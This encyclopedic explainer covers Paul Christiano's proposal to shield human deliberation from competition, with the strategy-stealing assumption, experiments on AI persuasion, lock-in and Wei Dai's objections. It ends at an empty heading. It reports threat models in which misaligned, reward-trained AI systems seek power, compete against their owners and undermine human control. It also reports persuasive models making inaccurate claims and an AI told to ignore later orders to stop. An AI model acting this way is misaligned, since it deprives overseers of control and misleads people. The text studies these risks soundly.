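# Paul Christiano's "Decoupling deliberation from competition" as a goal for alignment research

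## Christiano's proposal to shield human reflection from competition

"Decoupling deliberation from competition" is a long-term goal that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in a short, informal post in 2021. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Christiano suggested that solving it is one step towards the larger goal of giving people the time and safety to work out what they want, without the struggle for money and power deciding for them. AI systems that reliably act for their owners could carry on that struggle while the owners think.

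When he wrote the post, Christiano had recently left OpenAI, where he had led alignment research since 2017, and had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He still heads the Center, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

### What intent alignment leaves open

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) described an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He has since called this property "intent alignment", for example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

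The definition concerns only motive. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. If the assistant believes H likes apples and buys some, the assistant is aligned, even if H prefers oranges. Knowing more about H would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. An aligned AI can misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. An aligned AI should also try to find out what H wants, and weigh how much a question matters against how annoying it would be to ask.

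Christiano kept the definition narrow on purpose because he thought the problems it excludes were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. He also admitted that it is imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". Even if alignment succeeds, H may want foolish things or not know what to want. An aligned AI can help H think, but H still has to work out what to want. The 2021 post is about the conditions in which H and everyone else do this.

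### Why not simply stop competing?

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and from each other, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. "Competition" includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, political manoeuvring, running ads to persuade people, and fighting wars. Some activities, especially persuasion, belong to both categories.

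Christiano thinks competition and deliberation each shape the people who engage in them. When people and communities compete, they become the kind that can win a fight, delegate to whichever AI is available first, and adopt whichever ideologies spread best. When they deliberate, they become who they want to be, delegate to an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own, and adopt views they really believe.

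Christiano expected competition to accelerate and grow more complex over the following hundred years, especially as AI systems begin to replace humans and compete on their behalf. Human conversation cannot speed up in a comparable way. He feared that competitive pressure would derail deliberation and lead to a future humanity does not want. The post gives no probability for this.

One remedy is for Christiano's two stand-ins, Alice and Bob, to agree to stop fighting until they have worked out what they want and settled their differences. This pause would also have to stop any economic development that could put someone ahead later. If Alice spent the truce building power stations and chip factories, she would come out of it stronger than Bob, and Bob, foreseeing this, would have good reason to build too. Christiano called such a pause "a tall order". He did not dismiss it, but he thought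 it uncertain and distant enough that people would want a stopgap.

Christiano proposes decoupling as a stopgap. Alice and Bob keep competing, but they try to make sure that the result of their deliberation does not depend on how the competition is going. Pausing is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. Decoupling is more practical than a pause because it needs less agreement. One holdout can ruin a pause, but Alice can start handing her competitive affairs to someone else without asking Bob.

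### Alice and Bob, with and without AI

Without AI, Alice can do little to shield her deliberation from competition. She and Bob can compete now and plan to deliberate after the competition is over, or leave the deliberation to their descendants. But years of competing change people, so by the time Alice deliberates, her views will be partly a product of the competition.

Aligned AI could loosen the link between deliberation and competition. Alice and Bob each leave the earning, the fighting and their own protection to AI systems. The systems gather influence, and their owners decide how to use it later, when they understand their own wishes better. Eventually the AI systems do so much of the work that a human's contribution hardly matters. Alice then loses nothing by ignoring the competition and spending her time deliberating.

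For this to work, the AI systems have to be good at competing as well as aligned. They must protect Alice and Bob and isolate them from the effects of outside events. If Alice's AI is aligned but competes poorly, she has to return to competing herself or gradually lose influence.

Misaligned AI makes the problem worse than it would be without AI. In Christiano's worst case, the best way for Alice to compete is to build and empower AI systems that want to compete, and in the long run her AI competes with her too. She may see the danger and still go ahead, because Bob will if she doesn't. Humans then have little control over how their society's values develop, and civilisation ends up pursuing whatever goals the most competent AI systems typically have. Christiano calls this a "severe coupling", in which competition replaces deliberation rather than just distorting it.

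He now considers this case urgent. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, points out that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and undermine human control. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical, and that the industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also now favours a limited pause. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that AI companies should halt further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, a rival could steal a very powerful system, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Such a pause would allow time to work on security and control, and it is much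 narrower than the general halt to economic advantage that he doubted in 2021.

### Why delegation might work

Delegating to an AI would not help Alice much if an AI that answers to nobody could always beat hers. Christiano hopes this is not the case mainly because of an idea from an earlier post, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence".

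The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano uses the intuition but not the proof. He thinks that, to a crude approximation, trying to influence the future is a game symmetrical with respect to power, so what works for one holder of a given amount of power should work for another with the same amount.

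Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group is as effective as the AI at gaining influence, then all 100 players are in equivalent positions. Each can therefore expect 1% of the final influence, which gives humans 99% in total. This argument, which Christiano took from the researcher Jessica Taylor, does not require anyone to know the AI's best strategy. The humans might do better still by cooperating, for instance to shut the AI down.

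The argument depends almost entirely on the phrase "as effective". If a single setback halves what each human group has, the humans hold 49.5 units against the AI's 1, or about 98% of the total. But if the AI has a lasting growth advantage that doubles its resources relative to everyone else's in each round, then after seven rounds it has 128 units to the humans' 99, or 56% of the total. Alignment matters because if people can build highly capable AI but cannot get it to work for them, unaligned systems have a compounding advantage in thinking that no human group can copy.

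The influence also has to be flexible, because Alice does not yet know what she wants. An AI with one fixed goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can commit its resources to that goal from the first day. If Alice's AI copied that plan, she would end up with paperclip factories, when she needs things she can use for any purpose later, such as money, energy, computing power or a secure place to live. The assumption therefore has to be that for every good plan to achieve a particular long-term goal, there is a comparably good plan to gain power and leave open how to use it.

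Alice's instructions to the AI are correspondingly broad. In the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano explained that he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Wei Dai, who would become the main critic of the decoupling proposal, doubted that an AI that defers to its user could carry out such an order, since the user may not understand the subtle strategies the AI would have to copy. Christiano replied that the AI's estimate of which resources will be useful would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know, whether or not the user could have made that estimate. Dai and another commenter remained confused about whether such an AI would follow the user's present preferences or those the user would have after long reflection. Their confusion seems fair, because the scheme requires the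 AI to judge correctly what Alice would endorse at a stage when she cannot check its judgment.

Christiano does not think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true. He uses it as a default, starting from symmetry and then looking for whatever breaks it, and he discusses ten ways it could fail besides failure to solve alignment. Dai suggested calling it a "goal" or "framework" rather than an "assumption", since in practice the idea is to work on making it true, and Christiano agreed that this research goal could use a better name. Dai also said that the goal depends on flexible influence being enough to get people most of what they really want, and on the assumption not being too hard to make true. Someone who doubts either point has reason to pursue something else, such as an agreement among governments to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all.

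### What profit should not decide, and who gains

The scheme leaves Alice and Bob to decide what they want. Christiano noticed that discussions of alignment often drift to what people really want, or to how to handle humanity's conflicting desires. He considered these questions important and challenging, but thought it clear that the answers should not depend on which values are easiest to give AI. Working out what to do under uncertainty and disagreement is separate from finding the most profitable AI design. If that design happened to come with a drive to expand without limit, the drive could shape the future without anyone having chosen it.

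People with very different ethics can accept this modest premise. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic disagree about what is good, but neither has a reason to settle the disagreement by what is convenient to engineer.

Christiano acknowledged that putting the premise into practice is less neutral, and he expected any version of decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense. Some people may simply want something from Earth to spread throughout the universe, and they gain if decoupling fails because unchecked competition pushes toward that outcome. Many ways of protecting deliberation would limit advertising or shouting matches, which would hurt people with money to spend on ads and people whose positions sound best when shouted. These people may use their advantages to prevent decoupling while they still can.

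Many pauses would change the balance of power by making AI or military strength less valuable, so whoever leads in either has a reason to resist. Christiano expected conflict between people who prefer to pause and people who prefer to decouple, and among supporters of different decoupling strategies.

If the symmetry argument works, each group ends up with roughly the share of influence it started with. People who hold 1% of the world's resources when AI starts competing on their behalf keep about 1%, and people who hold nothing have no resources for an AI to increase. Decoupling on these terms protects everyone's deliberation from later competition, but it also preserves the results of earlier competition.

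### Slow reflection in a fast world

Philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a long, secure period in which humanity thinks about its values before making irreversible choices. Christiano's proposal serves the same purpose, but the reflection he describes can begin before the world calms down. A community of humans could go on living recognisable lives while AI systems do bewildering things elsewhere.

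Christiano imagines many of the people alive today continuing to be human in familiar, comfortable ways. They accept some benefits of technology, such as less hunger and sickness, and keep their distance from what they cannot comprehend. They may change faster than people have in the past, but never so fast that they risk losing their footing. Being able to make a person much smarter is no reason to rush to do it. Christiano admits that this may not be the best life available, but he favors it because "we still have a job to do", and the kinds of moral change that people know and trust come from talking, gradually refining norms and raising new generations. He calls this slow community the main thread of the human story, the part that determines the future. He expects people to hand responsibility to AI systems someday, but only after those systems have stopped seeming crazy.

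It is much less clear how long the slow community would have. When a commenter pressed him, Christiano said he had been imagining ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and that even this "might just not be realistic". His best guess, which he held without much confidence, was that people would finish deliberating at different times over years or decades, with agreements reached quickly beforehand to keep the slower ones from falling far behind.

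In the 2021 post, Christiano also wrote that explosive economic growth and approximate technological maturity, the point at which few major technologies remain to be invented, were likely within 50 to 100 years and "potentially much sooner". In November 2026, he told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

Measurements of AI progress also show a fast pace. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed this length doubling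 every four months, and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are largely software work, so the trend does not give a date for technological maturity.

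METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, and they did less well. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is awkward for Christiano's plan, because AI is already good at much of the work that wins competitions but weaker at the kind of thinking that is supposed to happen before anyone uses what they win.

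## How competition could still shape what people decide

Suppose developers solve intent alignment, and Alice's AI tries to do what she wants while it competes with Bob's. Christiano still did not expect her deliberation to be fully independent of that competition. Alice has to talk to other people to think well, and she eventually has to make a deal with Bob, and competition can influence her deliberation through both.

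### Persuasion

In the 2021 post, Christiano gives several reasons why Alice should keep talking to Bob. They need to reconcile what they want. Bob knows things she does not, and he may argue for his view better than she could. Contact with others also helps people stay sane. But in the same conversations, Bob can filter what he tells her, mislead her or play on her fears. If each suspects the other of this, each has a reason to become smarter quickly, to manipulate rather than be manipulated. That ruins the slow pace both would prefer, and it may push them to rely on unaligned AI.

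Intent alignment does not remove this danger. As Christiano pointed out in 2019, if an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants. An AI with a fixed goal cannot be redirected this way. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano thought people would find it much harder to cut themselves off from each other than from physical danger.

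Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano calls this problem asymmetric persuasion and credits Wei Dai with emphasising it. His example is a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", which might win converts more easily than a subtle set of values. Its supporters could then increase their numbers through persuasion, a strategy that people with subtler values could not copy. Christiano considered this problem more important than the weak point in Paul's AI because it matters even before powerful AI exists.

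Christiano did not want to condemn every change of values that comes from argument. Values have always drifted between generations, and this worried him perhaps ten times less than other kinds of drift, partly because later generations might be wiser. But if a computer searched possible arguments until it found one that made people want to maximise complexity, he would not conclude that the change was probably fine.

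### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI can already change political opinions in a short conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the treatment moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

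Much of the persuasive effect came from facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also built a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. This helped a small, freely available model match or beat a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so Bob could try this on Alice without a leading company's best AI.

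The issues were politically balanced, so the experiments suggest that any side can use the technique, but they don't show whether some values are inherently easier to persuade people to adopt. They give some evidence on whether liars have an advantage. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

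Much of AI's persuasive effect fades. In the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper fall for AI, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up. The effect of expert human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In another experiment in that paper, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

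Persuasion also seems much weaker in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation moved attitudes to universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations among 1,406 people. In the paper's field experiment, an assistant that subtly tried to persuade people during everyday use for eight weeks had little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had already doubted that people would sit through demanding political discussions outside a survey. These findings are only partly reassuring for Christiano's plan, because Alice's role in it is to have demanding discussions about what she wants.

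There is less evidence about values than about opinions on policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the chatbot was not meant to persuade. Its prompt named no values and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant. A conversation of up to ten minutes still moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with non-interactive AI material. The change was temporary, but it suggests that if Alice uses an AI as a thinking partner, it could tilt her conclusions without anyone intending it.

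Two weeks, or even four and a half months, is short compared with the years of deliberation Christiano has in mind. We also cannot infer from these results what repeated exposure to a far more capable persuader would do. And even if the effect wears off, that doesn't help much if Alice has already given her AI an irreversible instruction.

### Separation and agreements

One of Christiano's remedies is for Alice and Bob to deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time. They could still interact but would not genuinely learn from each other. They might also struggle to come back together, because either could have turned hostile while they were apart. Christiano thought negotiating in good faith with someone hostile might be very hard, at least until technological maturity. He suggested that they could share detailed records of their history, or that each could join a new community built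 for the purpose from sources the other trusts, and he called such approaches "exotic".

They could instead agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or divide into communities that each have their own. Christiano thought people might need to do this early if they began to suspect someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power. The rules would have to define manipulation, which could be hard. For example, a ban on pushing people towards particular values would not have covered the chatbot in *Deflecting the Value Compass*.

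One commenter worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation between groups. Small communities whose members trust each other could still deliberate among themselves, but outsiders couldn't tell their insights from manipulation. Christiano agreed that the line between competition and deliberation "doesn't seem crisp for groups". He expected the situation to be messy and wished for a better account of how to deliberate well despite that.

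### Bargaining after the winner is known

Alice and Bob also have to negotiate, and what they can get depends on how much power each has. Suppose they start talking before either knows who will win. They talk at a comfortable human pace while their AI systems compete at full speed. Before the two people reach an agreement, it becomes obvious that Alice has won.

At the start, Alice and her competitor both had good reason to promise to treat each other with respect. Suppose each had an even chance of ending up with 90% of the influence or 10%, and each dreaded getting 10%. Both would then have accepted a guaranteed half. Once Alice holds 90%, an even split would take 40 percentage points from her and she no longer needs protection from ending up with 10%, so if she is selfish, she will refuse.

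Christiano feared that if Alice and Bob rushed into a precise agreement, it would take them far from the process they would have chosen. He suggested making a minimal agreement quickly and leaving the details for later. They might promise to shut themselves off from news of the contest until they have a better agreement. Or they might promise that, long after the contest, they will divide resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed if they had never seen the result. Either promise needs some way to bind the winner, and the first also requires the AI systems to hide news of the contest from their owners.

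Another proposal works even if Alice and Bob didn't reach an agreement before one of them won. After winning, Alice waits for technology to advance and then simulates a Bob who won instead. If she does this carefully, she can no longer be sure that she really won, because she might be a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to decide how generously to treat her. She and the simulated Bob can then negotiate without either knowing who really won.

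Christiano called these ideas "pretty weird" and said he had no real account of the problem, though it worried him less than persuasion. The simulation helps Bob only if Alice chooses to run it. Her doubt about whether she is real gives her a selfish reason to be generous only if she thinks Bob would have run such a simulation had he won.

### Strategies the majority cannot copy

Christiano's case for delegation relies on each human group being able to match an unaligned AI that has similar resources. The mathematical argument he borrowed from Jessica Taylor concerns games in which the players' shares always add up to the same total, so it does not cover games in which a player can destroy what everyone is competing for.

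Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents have values X and 1% have values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents cannot copy this strategy, since 99 groups the size of the Y-agents' cannot each get half. They might be able to stop the Y-agents instead, and Christiano stresses that a majority can often do this. But he had no strong view on how serious such threats are, and could imagine them "being a big deal". Aligning AI does not rule them out, because the Y-agents could be people whose AI does exactly as they ask.

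Threats are also easier for those with less to lose. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, while an AI that serves people has to keep them alive, at least to find out what they want. But the paperclip AI might be the more vulnerable one, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. Agents who don't mind risking the world could also use productive but dangerous methods that others avoid. Christiano thought this was a smaller problem, because causing extinction deliberately seemed much easier than causing it by accident.

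Unaligned AIs may also find it easier to cooperate. If they can state their goals exactly, they can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together, which people who have not decided what they want cannot do. Christiano suggested that these people could share the proceeds of joint projects, vote on some uses, or pool resources for a later lottery and strike bargains before anyone knows who will win. He thought such arrangements would work well enough, especially among people who trust each other. Dai was less confident and warned that coordination could be hard.

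Even without threats or alliances, people may lose influence over the long-run future because they want to enjoy some of what they have. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests everything in the long-run future, while humans with 99% invest only a tenth of theirs. The AI invests 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI's share of the investment is 1/10.9, or about 9%. Christiano rounds this to 10%.

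He described this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might take back by taxing savers. Dai called this treatment "too glib". If people would later wish they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value. Dai was also unsure that the loss would happen only once.

That depends on how people spend. If they set aside their 9.9 units and reinvest all the returns, their savings grow as fast as the AI's and the AI stays at 9%. But suppose everyone earns 10% a year on their wealth, and humans spend nine-tenths of their earnings while the AI reinvests everything. Human wealth then grows by 1% a year and the AI's by 10%. After 50 years the AI has about 117 units to the humans' 163, or 42% of the total. An aligned AI could warn Alice about this, but if she insisted on spending, it would presumably let her.

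In a poll on Christiano's post, 23 readers estimated the chance that the strategy-stealing assumption is close enough to true to act on. Most were doubtful. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. The readers were volunteers from one online forum, so their answers are weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

### When the AI has to ask

Another commenter on the 2021 post doubted that Alice could stay out of the contest. In a strange enough situation, there may be no fact about what she intends; she may not know, and her AI may be unable to infer it. To find out, the AI has to make her think about the events it was supposed to keep away from her. The commenter expected such situations to become more common, because competitors gain by doing what their opponents have not thought of, and new technology keeps giving them ways to do this. The commenter thought people would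 soon be overwhelmed unless something strongly limited the competition.

Alice avoids some of these questions by giving her AI a broad instruction to gain flexible influence, which lets it choose between power stations and chip factories without asking her.

This works less well when the methods matter to her. Suppose her AI could gain a large advantage by flooding Bob's country with disinformation, or by threatening a war it expects never to fight. Alice may have no settled view on either. If the AI asks her, the competition takes up her attention and perhaps changes her, since people who make many such choices may get used to ruthless ones. If it holds back without asking, a less scrupulous rival may overtake it. Christiano noted in 2019 that strong preferences about how to gain resources probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous.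 Alice could give her AI a list of forbidden methods in advance, but the commenter argues that the hardest cases will be ones nobody foresaw.

### The pace of deliberation and the race for space

A commenter also pointed out that efficient competition to settle space would probably mean sending ships out as fast as possible, so that nobody else could claim the resources first. Some ships would travel too far apart to ever communicate again, which would make it harder for humanity to deliberate together.

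Christiano was optimistic that people would have plenty of opportunity to bargain before anyone left the solar system, because he expected that to take an "absurdly long" time, measured by how much thinking could happen first. He was much more concerned about destructive technologies that would require strong coordination long before then. But he accepted that if attack turned out to be easier than defence in space, people might need to settle matters in advance.

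He also estimated that each year of delay would reduce the future's value by only about a billionth. At that rate, a 30-year pause would reduce it by three parts in a hundred million, and a thousand-year pause by a millionth.

Delaying space settlement could hurt one person even if it did little harm to everyone together. If the nearby stars go to whoever arrives first, and Alice waits while Bob does not, Bob can take them and Alice may lose a lot. Christiano expected the world to abandon such a rule before settlement began, and to have strong global coordination by then. His optimism about space therefore depends on people having already solved much of the problem of competition.

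The commenter also pointed out that computers might deliberate quickly enough to finish before the ships left, but biological humans would not. Christiano agreed that human deliberation was so slow that it "would need to happen late". He did not know whether any pause would last long enough for it to matter, so he doubted that people would get even ten years. He hoped that quick agreements would protect slower people, but these would have the same drawback as any deal Alice and Bob make in a hurry.

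### Institutions that no longer need people

Competition could also take influence away from people even if no AI seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen through many small steps in the economy, culture and government. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy and vote, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over more of what people do.

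Christiano sees the same concern in an earlier account by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of how competition drives automation. In their account, institutions automate their internal work to operate faster. They then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies, because those complete deals faster too. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions becomes a slow partner and loses business, even if every AI involved does what its owner wants.

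In 2019 Christiano thought institutions were much weaker than people. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any individual, but he argued that this comes mostly from its alliance with its employees and shareholders, and that it uses most of its influence to pay them. In his view, companies behave antisocially because plenty of influential people want the profits. He did see a risk that society would come to optimise whatever institutions can easily measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes another of his essays from that year, which warns that machine learning could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe" this way. He also said he would worry more about institutions if AI alignment were not an issue, which is the situation he hopes to reach through decoupling.

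Automation removes half of the alliance he described. A company without employees still pays dividends but no wages. Aligned AI could therefore preserve shareholders' influence while people who live by their work lose theirs. Those without property would depend on governments that no longer needed their labour.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because AI development needs investment, electricity and working governments. If automation damages these, it could slow AI progress. That would make complete disempowerment less likely, but a slowdown caused by failing institutions would hardly give people the safety that Christiano wants for their deliberation.

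## Whether people reflect well without competition

Under competition, people and groups with bad judgement tend to lose influence to those with better judgement. Christiano calls this pressure "competitive discipline", and decoupling weakens it. In the 2021 post he called competition an important "sanity-check" on deliberation and found the idea of getting rid of it scary, though he favoured decoupling on balance.

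Christiano gives three cases. Alice decides she doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think seriously about the question. Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its wealth. Charlie is careless and, given long enough to deliberate, will build a misaligned AI or go insane. Normally, all three would lose influence to people who were more careful or cared more about having it.

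Suppose the wealth of Bob's community grows at 2% a year because of bad judgement, while its neighbours' wealth grows at 3%. After a century, its wealth relative to theirs will have fallen to 38% of its starting level. But if every community hands its investments to an equally capable, aligned AI, Bob's community also grows at 3% and keeps its share, because his AI understands markets even if he doesn't. Alice keeps her share too, and Charlie keeps his until the accident. Under perfect decoupling, nobody's resources depend on how well they think, and enormous resources could go to projects that no one really likes.

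Christiano said he is often grateful that some bad habits of thought will probably become obsolete. If deliberation were decoupled from competition, the only remedy for these habits might be to wait for people to "snap out of it".

### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the post, Dai was more worried than Christiano. He asked whether human deliberation has come as far as it has only because of competition, and whether few people, if any, know how to deliberate well without it.

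In Christiano's account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment. They spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to compete in living standards. Some groups may have hit on effective standards by chance, and competition then extended their influence.

Dai then argues that standards drift when this pressure weakens. Beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as good evidence, are partly social signals, so they can change much as fashions do, without getting any better. New technology also disrupts old habits without anyone intending it, and Dai thinks cable news and social media have done so recently. Christiano hopes people will keep such technology away from their deliberation until they are ready for it. Dai isn't sure how many will, and doing so would not reverse the drift that has already happened.

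In the past, a society whose reasoning deteriorated badly enough might lose out to its neighbours. Dai sees nothing that would correct this deterioration if AI keeps every society rich and safe.

Dai's argument depends heavily on its historical premise, which supports less than the argument needs. Competition spreads whatever helps a group win. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competitive pressure caused the rise of agriculture, which nobody chose. Competition plausibly rewards accurate beliefs about guns and crops, but it is much less clear why it would reward accurate beliefs about what is worth wanting, which is the subject of Alice's deliberation.

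Dai also doubted that past human deliberation is good evidence about a decoupled world. People think and speak largely to show intelligence, loyalty or wealth, which wins them status, careers, allies and mates. He asked what would happen to this motive once AI systems did the competing. Some of it would surely survive, since Alice's AI can earn money for her but can't make her friends admire her. That may not help, because if people keep using beliefs as signals after bad beliefs stop harming them, their beliefs can still drift without that harm to correct them.

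### Is there evidence of permanent backsliding?

Christiano saw the disagreement as one of degree. On the optimistic view, a few people go wrong and competition usefully weeds them out. On the pessimistic view, almost everyone goes wrong and progress is impossible without competition. On an even more pessimistic view, people would have to keep splitting into groups and letting selection act on them.

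Christiano did not see much evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. Many of the scenarios in which societies slide backwards seem to require violence or insecure property, and the decoupled world he has in mind offers everyone secure property rights and a high quality of life. He also considered whether a society that AI kept comfortable might stay stuck, since communist China perhaps changed course only because it was failing at basic practical problems. He didn't see much evidence for that either.

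Dai replied that he was observing severe backsliding in the present. He wasn't claiming direct evidence that it would be permanent, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. In local policy discussions, personal attacks had become normal, and people weighed arguments according to the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him had become certain that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, and he could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

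These are anecdotes, but they come from a rich country with fairly secure property, so they count a little against the idea that backsliding needs violence or insecurity. That country also has a lot of competition for money and votes. Dai could reply that only certain kinds of competition improve reasoning, but then Christiano's plan would not remove much useful discipline from present-day politics.

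Dai also asked why Christiano was so confident that people would eventually recover from bad ideas, and how they would do so. Dai (2026) later offered a limited answer in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He describes human morality as a kind of status game that mostly discourages careful philosophy, but finds hope in the fact that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long time. In the comments, Toby Ord was more optimistic. He pointed to three thousand years of progress, often at times when very few people had the freedom to think about such things. He expects people to succeed if they remove the traps and allow enough time.

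Those three thousand years were also full of conquest and rivalry. The record shows that people can improve their moral views, but we can't tell from it whether they would have done so without competitive pressure. One commenter attributed the improvement to a network of people who have different blind spots and correct each other's errors, which could continue after decoupling if they kept talking. Another credited technology, which had made it easier to behave well and more damaging to be seen behaving badly.

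### How much value is at stake

Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly, for example by never recovering from a bad idea or by telling their AI systems to lock one in. His answer was easily more than 50%.

Christiano guessed that, without competitive discipline, people would lose 10% of the potential value to "easy" failures, roughly those that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might cut the easy failures in half but would not address most of the hard ones. On these figures, it would reduce the total loss from about 20% to about 15%.

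Perfect decoupling would therefore be worthwhile if competition would otherwise destroy more than 5% of the future's value in other ways. Christiano gave no figure for that harm. Dai's estimate doesn't settle the question either, because he did not say how much of the loss competition would prevent. If competition prevented half of a 50% loss, giving it up would reduce the future's value by 25 percentage points. If it prevented almost none, people would deliberate badly with or without decoupling. All of these numbers are guesses that Christiano and Dai exchanged in a comment thread, and Christiano warned that even the categories had fuzzy borders.

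### Lock-in and how to limit it

Christiano thought the easy failures came mainly from the ability to lock in a bad view, rather than from ordinary bad deliberation. People have always made mistakes, but their children could reject those mistakes. An aligned AI could prevent that. For example, Bob's community might order its AI to enforce the community's creed forever and ignore any later order to stop. The AI would be doing what its owners wanted when they gave the order.

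The size of the risk then depends on when such commitments become possible and how people feel about them at the time. Christiano called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought totalitarianism accounted for a small minority of the risk, though people often associate the two. He wasn't sure whether a totalitarian society would be better or worse in this respect than a global democracy, and a majority can also bind its descendants to a mistake.

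The remedy he favoured most was to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. This targets what he sees as the main cause and lets the rest of the decoupling plan go ahead. The rules would be awkward to write, though, because decoupling also needs binding commitments. Alice and Bob may have to bind whoever wins to treat the loser decently, and secure property rights are a long-lasting commitment. A workable rule would have to allow promises about how people treat each other while stopping people from fixing what their descendants may believe. The restriction also wouldn't help a community that stays wrong without binding anyone, which is closer to what Dai fears.

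Christiano also suggested keeping "safe" kinds of competition. States could compete to be great places to live, which is much better than fighting wars. If people can leave, a badly run state loses them. But this only discourages mistakes that make life worse for residents. Bob's community could be delightful to live in, thanks to its AI, and still have insane plans for the distant future.

People could also impose discipline on themselves. A careful deliberator would look for choices that would make them lose out in open competition, then think hard about whether they endorsed those choices. Alice might notice that her indifference would normally make her lose everything, and ask herself whether she really is indifferent. Christiano feared that most people are not careful enough to do this unprompted, so he considered temporary paternalistic restrictions, which society would relax once people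 had shown reasonably high competence. But if standards of reasoning have already drifted, the people who judge that competence may have drifted too, and they may also enjoy having that power. Christiano had no settled view on these questions.

### Hanson on the long reflection

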